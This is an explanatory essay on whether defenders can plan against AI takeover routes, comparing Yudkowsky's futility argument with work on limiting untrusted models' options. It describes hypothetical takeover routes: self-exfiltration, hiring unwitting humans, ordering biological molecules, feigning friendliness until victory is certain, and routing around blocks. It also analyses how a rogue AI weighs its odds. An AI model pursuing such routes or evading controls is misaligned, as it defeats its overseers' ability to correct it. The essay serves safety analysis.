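# Can defenders plan against AI takeover routes they cannot foresee?

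## What a takeover route is, and why people list them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains lasting power over people against their will. Researchers in AI safety study this possibility because developers are building systems that act on their own for long stretches, and because nobody can yet confirm what goals such a system has. A *takeover route* is a sequence of steps by which an AI system could gain that power. For example, the system might copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control, raise money there, and hire people who do not know whom they are working for. Some researchers think defenders should list such routes and block them. Others think listing them is nearly useless, because an AI clever enough to take over would use a route nobody had listed.

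Much of the same literature discusses *loss of control*, a wider idea than takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that most discussion under that name concerns takeover by capable AIs with the wrong goals, but argues that people could also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe a passive form of loss of control, in which people hand decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure until nobody can properly oversee them. Neither case involves a takeover route, because no AI takes steps to get power.

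### Threat models

A takeover route by itself is only a story. Security specialists use such stories in a *threat model*, an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. The US standards agency NIST classifies *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system.

The managers of a bank planning against robbery might write down who could take the money: an armed stranger, a burglar at night, or a clerk with debts. The stranger needs a weapon and cash within reach of the counter. The burglar needs tools and time alone with the safe. The clerk needs only the authority to move money between accounts and a reason to think that nobody will check. Once the managers have listed these requirements, they can see what to spend on. They keep little cash at the counter, fit an alarm that brings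 the police before a burglar can open the safe, and require a second signature on large transfers.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, gave this kind of planning a form that people can calculate with. The attacker's goal sits at the top of a diagram, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. In his example the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or see to it beforehand that the installation is faulty, and each of these can branch again. Where the branches are alternatives, the goal costs as much as the cheapest of them:

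cost(goal) = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Where the attacker has to complete every step, the costs add up instead. In one version of Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker could hire thugs for that amount.

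That tells the owner where to spend next. But the figure at the top is a minimum over the attacks that somebody thought of. If everyone forgot one, the true cost may be lower than the tree shows, but it cannot be higher. Schneier advised handing the tree to someone else, letting them add what they could think of, and repeating this, possibly for months. He admitted that one might still miss an attack. This is normal in security work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Threat model* entry, written for ordinary computer users, starts from the premise that nobody can guard against every trick, and advises readers to concentrate on who might want their data and how those people might get it.

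### What a list of routes is for

People list takeover routes for three different purposes, and a list that is good enough for one may be no good for another.

The least demanding reason to list takeover routes is to show that a takeover is possible at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this in a long list of reasons to expect disaster. In his example, an AI uses the internet to order custom biological molecules and to get help from a person who doesn't know who is asking, and it ends up with microscopic machines that copy themselves. He calls this a "lower-bound model" because a sufficiently powerful system could do at least this much. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even "merely human-level" AIs could win by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in population and resources.

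One workable route is enough for an argument of this kind. That route doesn't have to be likely, and hundreds of others can go unlisted without weakening the argument. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point about the extinction story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write in the book's online *Resources for Part II* that the story is not a prediction, because each turn in a story can be plausible while the whole becomes very improbable. (Ten independent turns with an 80 per cent chance each have about an 11 per cent chance of all happening.) They hold that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, since many paths lead to it.

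A list is much harder to use for planning defences. The defender wants to conclude that *no* workable route remains open, but if defenders block routes one at a time, one workable route missing from the list makes that conclusion false. Showing that the route in Yudkowsky's example would fail, or blocking it, deals with only that route.

Developers and regulators also use lists to decide what to test a model for. If many routes require an AI to deceive its overseers, it makes sense to test whether the model deceives. Uuk and colleagues, for example, used published threat models to identify eight properties that would contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation, persuasion and autonomous replication (a system's ability to make and run copies of itself). They then graded 19 studies that had looked for these properties in AI systems, asking whether each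 study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced a result that would carry over to real use.

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a grade that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. They found two studies on autonomous replication, which pointed in opposite directions. No study did well on relevance to real use, mostly because the experimenters had worked in artificial settings. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict does not show that newer ones are safe, and they warn that such assessments may lag behind what the best systems can do.

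Omissions also weaken testing. If the threat models leave out an important ability, nobody tests for it, and the AI passes even if it has that ability. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts this among the ordinary problems of evaluation, because developers may not know all the capabilities they should look for.

The dispute is about listing routes for defence and for testing. Hardly anyone involved objects to naming a route to show that routes exist. Yudkowsky named one himself, but he does not think blocking it would make people safe.

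### Which AI the defender faces

How much an omission matters depends on the attacker. Schneier pointed out that in ordinary security, a defender can usually ignore bribery and blackmail when worried about bored graduate students, but not when worried about organised crime.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly picture the attacker as a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. (Carlsmith's definition is stricter and requires the AI to be vastly better at all of them.) Defenders may first face a *modestly superhuman model*, which is somewhat better than the best humans at many tasks but not all. Carlsmith writes of "human-level-ish" AIs in roughly this range and expects their abilities to be uneven, so a model might outdo every expert at one kind of work and lag behind at another. There is no sharp line between modestly superhuman models and superintelligences,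 and much of the disagreement about whether defenders can keep up comes from people picturing different systems.

An *untrusted model* is an AI whose aims its developers cannot vouch for, and which they therefore treat as a possible adversary. It may be entirely well-behaved. The label does not refer to capability, although in practice more capable models tend to be the untrusted ones. Carlsmith, who takes the distinction from earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues, gives human workers and very weak systems such as GPT-4 as examples of trusted labour, meaning that one can assume they are not scheming against the safety measures. His standard example of untrusted labour is a second copy of the model that needs watching.

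### Aims and options

Most banks protect themselves against their own clerks in two ways. They try to employ people who don't want to steal, and they arrange things so that a clerk who did want to steal could not get away with much.

AI safety has the same division. *Alignment* is work on giving an AI aims that would not lead it to take over even if it could. *Limiting options* means reducing what an AI can do, whatever its aims, by changing its capabilities or its surroundings. An AI is *misaligned* if its aims differ from what its developers intend.

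Carlsmith describes the AI's choice in a way that shows where each kind of work applies. On his account an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best alternative, by its own lights. How good the rogue option looks depends on the chance of success, on how much the AI wants the power it would gain, on how much it dislikes the methods required, and on how much it would mind failing. Alignment changes the wants and dislikes. Limiting options leaves them as they are and brings down the chance of success. A developer might do this by withholding certain abilities from the model, or by hardening the place where it runs, or by helping the rest of the world to prepare for an escape. For the surroundings Carlsmith uses the comparison of a prison, which has guards who notice and respond as well as bars that simply stay where they are. (He also discusses offering an AI something in return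 for cooperation, which alters its options without limiting them.)

Either approach could be enough if it worked fully. Uuk and colleagues write that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, and that people might still control a misaligned one with sufficient safety measures.

But the two approaches differ in how much the defender has to foresee. An AI that does not want power won't seize it by any route, listed or not, so successful alignment would make the list unnecessary. For Carlsmith, the central difficulty with limiting options is what he calls superhuman strategies, meaning plans for gaining power that people could not have come up with themselves, or could not recognise as dangerous while the AI was carrying them out. People cannot knowingly close off a plan they could never have thought of, or interrupt one that looks harmless to them. He says this is the main reason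 writers on alignment have traditionally doubted that anyone could keep a powerful AI safely confined. The better people are at foreseeing attacks, or at least recognising them in progress, the more they can expect from limiting options, but if they are bad at both, nearly everything depends on the AI's aims.

Yudkowsky claims that safety has to come from the AI's aims, but most of his list is about why he thinks nobody knows how to align an AI reliably. For example, developers train a model on its outward behaviour, and a system that was deliberately fooling them could behave the same way as one with good aims. He expects both approaches to fail on the current course, which is a large part of why he is so pessimistic.

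### The dispute since 2022

One entry in Yudkowsky's 2022 list is that people cannot foresee all the options of an AI smarter than they are. Threat modelling has since become regular work for AI developers and their regulators. Carlsmith describes the evaluation of dangerous capabilities as already a core part of safety work at the leading companies. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI have to assess and reduce four systemic risks, and Uuk and colleagues note that loss of control is among them. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares, who is MIRI's president, made their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Steven Adler points out in his review, they do not claim to know the steps by which a superintelligence would win. They argue that the steps are hard to predict but the outcome is easy, just as nobody can track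 the molecules of an ice cube in a cup of water but everybody knows that it will melt.

Despite the tone of their argument, both camps accept that a misaligned superintelligence with free rein would be very dangerous. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* call it "a dicey affair" to counter or contain such a system. Carlsmith is hopeful about limiting the options of weaker models, but even he thinks that by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, people will probably also need a mature science of controlling its motives. Outside the two camps, however, a review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Some researchers have not given up on containing even a superintelligence. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* builds on work at RAND, a US research institute,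 about limits in computation and physics that no intelligence could overcome, though the claim that safeguards could rest on those limits is still a hypothesis.

Neither camp believes anyone could list all of a superintelligence's possible plans. Incomplete lists are normal in security. Schneier's remedy, to have a second person review the list and to spend a few more months on it, is sensible against burglars, but it helps only to the extent that the second person can think of what the attacker will think of.

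## The case that listing routes is futile

Against a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and those who agree with him think a second reviewer would hardly help at all. Their argument is scattered over his 2022 list and several companion pieces, such as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia to which he contributed heavily. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence considers plans that people do not consider, so nobody can predict exactly what it will do.
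2. It acts in a world that people only partly understand. Some of its best plans would look useless to them even if they saw those plans beforehand.
3. People can still expect it to get what it is after, because that is what being better at planning means.
4. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power, so it will want power unless its aims rule that out.
5. If defenders block the routes they have listed, it will take the best route still open.
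6. Losing to it once would be final, so nobody could learn from the failure and try again.

So anyone who runs a superintelligence is safe only if it is aligned, meaning that it would not take over even if it could.

Much of the theoretical work behind the argument goes into showing that it is reasonable, even if it sounds odd, to be very confident about how things will end while being very unsure what an AI will do.

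### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

The novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To write such a character convincingly, Vinge would have had to think of what the character would think of.

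*Vinge's principle* is the general form of this. Nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be that smart themselves. Arbital explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could foresee Deep Blue's move in every position could play those moves against Kasparov and do exactly as well. The programmers at IBM could not play chess at that level, so to build a program that could, they had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves.

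But they did know that it would try to win and what criterion it used to choose moves. They could predict the outcome of its moves better than the moves themselves. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident about the outcome.

The RandomBlue thought experiment shows how someone can predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict the moves. A club player faces Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, writes down a probability for every legal move. She doesn't need to be good at chess for these to be honest probabilities, since if there are 20 legal moves she can always write 5 per cent beside each. Deep Blue is then replaced with RandomBlue, which has no chess knowledge built in and picks its moves at random, using the probabilities she would have written for Deep Blue. If she gives a certain knight move 30 per cent against Deep Blue, she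 has to give it 30 per cent against RandomBlue. Her predictions for any single turn are the same for both opponents, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and can reasonably hope to beat RandomBlue.

The difference comes out when something unlikely happens. Say she gave 1 per cent to an odd-looking retreat of the queen. If RandomBlue plays it, the draw has landed on a move that she had good reason to think poor, and her prospects improve. If Deep Blue plays it, her prospects get worse. Deep Blue plays a move z only when

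EU(z) > EU(y) for every other legal move y

where EU(z) is its estimate of how likely it is to win after playing z. The other moves include the one she thought was best. Perhaps that move was weaker than she believed, but for the retreat to beat all the alternatives at once, it probably has some merit that she hasn't seen.

RandomBlue's chance of having blundered also grows with each move. If her sheet gives a total probability of 5 per cent on each turn to moves that are in fact blunders, RandomBlue has about an 87 per cent chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. Deep Blue is much less likely to blunder, because it looks ahead before choosing.

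A player with unlimited time to calculate could work out Deep Blue's reply every time, so RandomBlue, drawing its moves from her sheet, would play like Deep Blue. A real player can't do that, so her belief that Deep Blue chooses well contains information about the game that she can't write on the sheet.

Yudkowsky and Soares updated the argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online resource for their 2025 book. They write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a current chess program, but could easily predict who would win. A person can know all the rules of chess without working out everything that follows from them. Stockfish can't work out everything either, but it works out more than a person does. They apply this to AIs that act in the world, arguing that as such an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but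 it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goals.

This is a good answer to the objection that the two beliefs contradict each other, but it does not establish that the smarter side will win. The club player knows from Deep Blue's record that it is much stronger, and they start with equal pieces. There is no record of superintelligences competing with humanity, and the two sides would not start out equal.

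### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turned Vinge's principle into a formal impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI*. He uses "unpredictability" to mean that people cannot always predict exactly what an intelligent system will do to achieve its ultimate goals, even if they know those goals.

His proof takes only a few lines. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

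The proof works only if "accurately" means accurately in every case. A child can predict how a superintelligence would block three in a row at noughts and crosses without being a superintelligence. Yampolskiy therefore proved that nobody will predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions correctly. The proof does not establish how many they would get wrong or whether those would be the ones that mattered.

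He acknowledges that people may still do better than chance at predicting such a system statistically, and he suggests a rough rule that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Surprise can be measured by how far the predictor's beliefs shift on seeing what the agent did. If the rule is right, an AI slightly smarter than people would be only slightly unpredictable.

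Yampolskiy thinks that some standard safety mechanisms will fail on advanced systems. He concludes that unpredictability makes a 100 per cent safe AI impossible, but that people can still work towards a safer one. This is a much weaker claim than that planning is futile.

### Plans that people would not recognise

Being unable to predict a plan would matter less if people could recognise one when they saw it. A bank manager who can't guess how a burglar will get in may still recognise a ladder under the window as a sign of a break-in.

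Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot think of all the options it has. The agent is *strongly* uncontainable if it can also use facts that people don't know, so that they would not recognise its plan as workable even if they saw it in advance.

The standard example is an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand the idea of running cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if they saw an accurate drawing of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to expect it to produce cold air, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

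Even if someone listing takeover routes happened to include the one an AI would use, reviewers would reject it as nonsense.

Three points in MIRI's edition of Yudkowsky's list describe how this would affect the people running an AI. According to point 28, they cannot foresee everything the AI might do, because it searches options that people don't. Point 29 concerns the AI's output, such as a design or a piece of advice. The output takes effect through the real world, and people don't understand the world well enough to tell from the output whether the consequences will be good. Point 36 applies the air conditioner example, here with a thirteenth-century observer, to the human mind. People understand their own brains poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis show. Yudkowsky thinks that someone up against a superintelligence in such a domain should expect to lose to "magic", meaning a strategy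 that they could watch from start to finish without understanding why it worked.

Arbital qualifies the idea behind point 28. An AI that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it happens to search where they find it hard to look. Surprising behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an AI is more competent than people overall.

Yampolskiy reproduces a historical argument from Arbital that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, even though people in both belonged to the same species, and that it would be strange if ours were the first generation to know all the real laws of the universe. This is a good reason to expect that unknown facts exist, but a weaker reason to expect an AI to find them through intelligence alone. Air conditioning, for example, came out of centuries of experiments by many people, and a medieval genius thinking alone would probably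 not have arrived at it.

Yudkowsky replies that a smarter mind needs less evidence. His example, in point 1 of the list, is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. He accepts that there is some theoretical limit, since one bit of new information can at most halve the probability left on the hypotheses under consideration, but he thinks the limit is very high. However, AlphaZero had the exact rules of Go and could play as many games as it needed, advantages that an AI acting in the world would lack.

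In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist outside MIRI, also expects a superintelligence to have options that people could not have dreamed of. He points out that nobody can give a direct example, because anyone who gave one would have dreamed of it, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one of his stories, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies, so they set up anteater farms and release the animals next to the ants to spear as many as possible. The ants could not have anticipated this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer thinks that people might likewise "never know, or even be able to know, what hit us".

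He admits that the comparison assumes an enormous gap. He suspects that many people who write about aligning superintelligence really have in mind an AI that is less far above us than we are above ants.

### What blocking a route achieves

The argument also requires the AI to have strong options, since surprise alone does no harm. In point 2 of the list in MIRI's edition, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with any reasonably wide channel for influencing the world would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming capabilities independent of human infrastructure.

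His nanotechnology example belongs to this point. He uses nanotechnology because people have analysed in some detail what physics allows there, and he thinks that even the low estimates are enough for an AI to win. The example is a lower bound in the ordinary mathematical sense, not a forecast. Let p(r) be the chance that route r succeeds, and let R be the set of all routes open to the AI, including the ones that nobody has thought of. An AI that picks its best route has a chance of

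P = max p(r), taken over every r in R

and P cannot be smaller than p(nanotechnology). If the AI sees something better, it will do that instead.

Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem, which means working out a protein's shape from its sequence. He says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts those shapes. He has a point, but predicting a protein's shape is still far from designing working machines out of proteins, and the lower bound is only as reliable as the engineering in the example.

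The same formula shows why, on this view, blocking a named route gains so little. If the defenders perfectly block every route they list, the AI can still take the best of the others. Suppose three listed routes would succeed with probabilities of 90, 80 and 70 per cent, and a fourth, unlisted route with a probability of 85 per cent. Blocking the three listed routes lowers the AI's chance of success only from 90 per cent to 85. The more routes people have never looked at, the more likely it is that one of them is nearly as good as the best one they found.

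The replacement will often be close to what the defenders have just ruled out. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a developer who adds a penalty to an AI's goals to exclude some bad behaviour. The AI's next-best option may be the most similar behaviour that doesn't trigger the penalty, and *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that this may be just as dangerous. Both pieces are about patches to an AI's goals, but an AI would reason the same way about a barrier in its surroundings. Alignment has the same problem when developers try to give an AI good aims by forbidding one act after another, because they are relying on a list too.

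The example depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. If the best unlisted route had a 5 per cent chance, blocking the other three would cut the AI's chance from 90 per cent to 5 per cent. Vinge's principle doesn't show which number is right. Yudkowsky is confident that the real figure is high because of the claims in points 2 and 36 about how much is physically possible and how little people understand. The calculation also assumes that each block removes only one route, but people who favour limiting the AI's options hope to remove things that many routes need.

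### From options to aims

If people can't show that a superintelligence has no workable route to takeover, they have to rely on its not wanting to take one. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion in point 9 of the list, where he argues that a safe system powerful enough to be useful would be able to kill everybody, but its builders would have designed it not to. MIRI's edition compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown.

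In his view, an AI won't have good aims by default, and it doesn't need to hate anyone to be dangerous. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would do better with more resources and no programmers able to interfere. It would also benefit from seeming friendly until it was almost certain of winning. The same means tend to serve very different goals, a pattern known as *instrumental convergence*.

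Vinge's principle does not rule out alignment, because alignment does not require anyone to know what the AI will do next. The IBM team could not foresee Deep Blue's moves, but they knew the moves would tend towards winning because they had built it to win. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as saying that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a superintelligent civilisation would be able to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly what the world would look like.

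The IBM team wrote goals into its system, but developers train a modern AI. In point 10, Yudkowsky observes that they can't do this by letting the AI attempt something lethal and correcting it afterwards. The AI has to learn good behaviour while its mistakes are survivable and keep it when they no longer are, and he adds in point 3 that this has to work on the first critical try. He doesn't regard the problem as impossible, and writes that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

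Conitzer has a different reason to doubt that alignment would work. Even if a superintelligence were willing to follow instructions, people might lack the concepts to tell it what they wanted. Strictly speaking, the premises leave one other way to be safe, which is not to build a superintelligence.

### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. His *Control Inversion* (2025) makes a related case that depends more on speed than on secret plans.

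Aguirre compares humanity to the human head of a company who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive slept for eight hours, nearly 17 days would pass for the staff, and a year at the company would pass in about a week of the executive's life. Jack Clark (2025), who works at the AI company Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 435* that the staff mean well but can't keep waiting for somebody who is hardly ever available. They develop procedures for getting around the executive and gradually take over the real decisions. Clark finds this "quite persuasive".

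Nobody in this story does anything a threat modeller would have listed. Each workaround is sensible, but together they leave the executive with little more than a title. Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people would essentially be unable to do this with a superintelligence, even a perfectly aligned one, because the differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control either impossible or meaningless. He goes further here than Yudkowsky, who would count an AI that reliably spared people as a success whether or not they controlled it.

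Aguirre assumes the factor of fifty for the sake of comparison. An executive could also insist on approving every action, but the company would then slow to the executive's pace. Aguirre answers that competitive races and economic pressure push people to delegate, so a company that waited would lose to others that did not. The Future of Life Institute (2025) therefore presents the study as a correction to the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain power and wealth from it. Aguirre allows for one technical way out in theory. Developers might keep control if they used formally verified systems, which are mathematically proved to meet a specification, and expanded the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of the industry's current priorities.

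### Limits that the holders accept

None of these writers claims that a smarter agent is all-powerful. Arbital says that Vinge's principle may fail in an extremely simple, closed domain, because people may already know the best play. For example, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategies.

The exception is narrower than it looks, because the computer that plays the game is part of the world. In an example on Arbital, a program turns some of its circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. *Rich domain* calls a setting "rich" if it is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and if its known workings don't let them easily rule things out. It ranks noughts and crosses played in the real world as richer than Go considered purely as logic.

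Well-understood science provides a firmer limit. In another example Yampolskiy takes from Arbital, no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals, because chemists know the relevant rules very precisely and know where they come from. He also repeats the argument that the absence of visible aliens is weak evidence that even the most capable agents can't travel faster than light, since if some civilisation could, it would be harder to explain why none has reached us. These limits would stop an AI that depended on impossible physics, but they would be of little use against one that relied on money and persuasion.

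Point 36 of the list matters more for the dispute about defences. Yudkowsky writes there that boxing, or sealing an AI off from the world, "can only work on relatively weak AGIs". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with broad abilities like those of people.) He means this as a warning, but he also concedes that containment can work on some systems, and he does not say where "relatively weak" ends. Elsewhere in MIRI's edition, he writes that anything substantially smarter than people is a threat at any realistic level of capability, and that a generally much smarter AI could probably get out if people merely looked at its output. A modestly superhuman model falls between the systems he thinks a box could hold and those he thinks it could not. He sees little value in boxing even the weaker ones, because he expects somebody else to build a stronger system soon afterwards.

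## The case for limiting what an untrusted model can do

Other researchers think systems weak enough for a box to hold deserve much more attention than Yudkowsky gives them, because developers will build them first. They believe defenders can limit what these systems can do without predicting their plans.

Defenders begin by assuming that an untrusted model is hostile, then ask what a hostile model with its abilities could achieve where it will run. If it could achieve nothing very bad, its real aims hardly matter for safety. A bank's rule requiring a second signature works the same way, since the manager doesn't have to accuse anyone or know which clerk is tempted to steal.

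Developers can investigate what a model could achieve more easily than they can investigate its motives. One way is what Carlsmith calls stress-testing, in which a friendly team tries to beat the defences. He adds that the team has to be roughly as capable as the model and really try to succeed, and that even a capable team might miss a route the model would find. If the team fails, that is some evidence that the defences would hold against a model of similar ability, but no human team could stand in for a superintelligence.

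Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and others defend this general approach for the first models powerful enough to be dangerous.

### Capabilities and surroundings

Developers can limit a model's options by restricting its capabilities or its surroundings. For example, a developer who wants a model to do bookkeeping might leave the biology of dangerous diseases out of its training. This limits the model's capabilities, but not reliably, because the model may work out the missing biology or learn it from other material.

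Carlsmith divides an AI's surroundings into the local environment, which is roughly the developer's own premises, and the rest of the world. In the local environment, a company could let a model draft letters but give it no means of sending them. In the rest of the world, governments could agree in advance how to respond to an escaped AI, to reduce the damage it would do. The local environment is easier to control because a developer can insist that someone review everything a model does there, whereas nobody can guarantee that every political leader will refuse to help a rogue AI.

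These limits make the model less useful. If it can't send letters, a person has to send them, and a model that couldn't affect anything would be perfectly safe but nearly useless. Carlsmith accepts that people must give an advanced AI some room to act if they want its full benefit, which makes it harder to close off the dangerous options. Companies in a hurry will be tempted to give it more room.

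Developers can also limit capabilities only so far, because a system that is weak at most things isn't a superintelligence. But Carlsmith thinks a superintelligence's exact level of capability could matter. It might be much more persuasive than any person, but people might still resist it with help from weaker AIs that were also superhuman.

Limits can also help without closing every route, as Carlsmith's comparison between an AI's best rogue option and its best alternative shows. Let p be the chance that the AI's best attempt succeeds, and let W, L and C be how much it values winning, failing and cooperating. It goes rogue when

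pW + (1 − p)L > C

which, as long as it prefers winning to failing, is the same as

p > (C − L) / (W − L)

If an untrusted model values winning at 100, failing at 0 and cooperating at 20, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. Defenders who cut that chance from 30 per cent to 10 remove its reason to try, even though the route is still open. But if it values winning at 1,000, the threshold falls to 2 per cent and the same defences aren't enough. Nobody knows these values for a real model, so a defender who assumes the worst will want the chance of success as low as possible.

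### Prevention, deterrence and alignment

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argued that researchers had given up too early on limiting what AIs can do. They wrote that people deal with bad actors in three ways. People prevent crimes with locks and secure computer systems. They deter them with punishments and, on a larger scale, with the threat of nuclear retaliation. They also raise children not to want to commit crimes, which corresponds to alignment. According to Barak and Edelman, AI safety researchers had mostly worked on alignment because they expected AIs to become too powerful for prevention or deterrence.

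Barak and Edelman were not convinced. They thought AI tools might let people prove mathematically that far more software is secure, and so keep attackers out of sensitive systems. This work would be useful against human criminals even if no AI ever went rogue.

Carlsmith devotes much less of the essay to deterrence, which works by lowering L, the value of failing, in the inequality above. If failure is worth −20 to the AI instead of 0, the threshold rises from 20 per cent to about 33 per cent. He is very wary of threatening AIs, for moral as well as practical reasons, and would rather raise C by offering them something for cooperating.

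### Who is competing with whom

The main argument of the essay is about the contest itself. People often picture a takeover as a battle between AIs and humans, which the AIs eventually win because they are smarter. Barak and Edelman think this gets the sides wrong. In a chess match the human player isn't allowed to consult a computer, but people defending themselves against a rogue AI would use every tool they had, including other AIs. (The journalist Timothy Lee has his own objections to the chess comparison.)

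So they divide AIs by how far ahead their goals reach. A short-term AI produces something that people can judge on its merits, such as software or a bridge design. A long-term AI pursues a strategy over years, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until they see its results. Taking over the world is a long-term goal, so the contest that matters is between humans assisted by short-term AIs and a long-term AI, which may have short-term AIs of its own.

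They argue that loss of control requires two things to be true. First, someone has to build a powerful AI with long-term goals, which they accept for the sake of argument. Second, in several key fields, *only* AIs with long-term goals can be powerful. If that is false, people can have tools about as good as the rogue AI's without giving those tools long-term goals. Most of the essay argues against this second hypothesis.

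One line of attack concerns training. *Reinforcement learning* is a method in which a system tries things out and developers reward it for good results. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end. The chance of getting as far as the reward is then

(1 − q)^H

With a 5 per cent risk of failure at each step, a system completes 100 steps only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so it rarely receives anything to learn from. AlphaZero could avoid this problem by replaying positions, but nobody can reset the real world and try again. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems mostly on short tasks.

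They also expected such systems to keep short-term goals. GPT-3, an early language model, learned by predicting one word at a time. If its goal had been a high total score over a long text of its own, it could have written "blah" over and over. It would have lost points at first, then scored almost perfectly because the next word was so easy to guess. It didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. They admit in a footnote that short-term training might produce long-term goals by accident, but they think preventing this would be easier than aligning a system that is meant to have such goals.

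This part of the essay is out of date. In 2022 the essay could reasonably say that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it heavily, including on tasks with many steps.

### Does a chaotic world protect people?

Barak and Edelman's best-known claim is that intelligence gives diminishing returns as plans get longer. Weather forecasters with powerful computers predict the next few days much better than simple rules of thumb do, but their advantage shrinks further ahead, and eventually the best model does no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think the same is true of business and politics, because they involve large numbers of people who are hard to predict. An AI could be a brilliant engineer and still have little advantage over a human at running a company.

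Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI at the top of a firm. An AI adviser suggests a decision and explains what it should achieve, for example that selling a product at a loss will win a larger share of the market. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after a player works through an enormous number of possible replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly for years. They see little or no evidence that strategies with no short explanation work outside games.

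For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, yet the chief executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

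This is weak evidence, because companies also choose leaders for their confidence, experience and connections, and choosing for those will lower the average test score even if intelligence helps at every level. The data also cover only the range of human ability, so we can infer little from them about a mind well outside it.

The claim about chaos is more plausible, but chaos may not protect anyone, because an attacker can replace one long plan with a series of short ones. A sailor who predicts the next hour's wind better than the others, and adjusts every hour, will win most races without knowing the wind three weeks ahead. Similarly, a rogue AI could get into one computer system, see what was there, and then decide on its next step. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AIs to surpass people at hacking, which is a short-term skill by their definition.

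Chaos doesn't weaken the point about instrumental convergence either. A rogue AI can collect money and computing power without knowing what it will use them for, and if anything, an uncertain future makes general-purpose resources more attractive.

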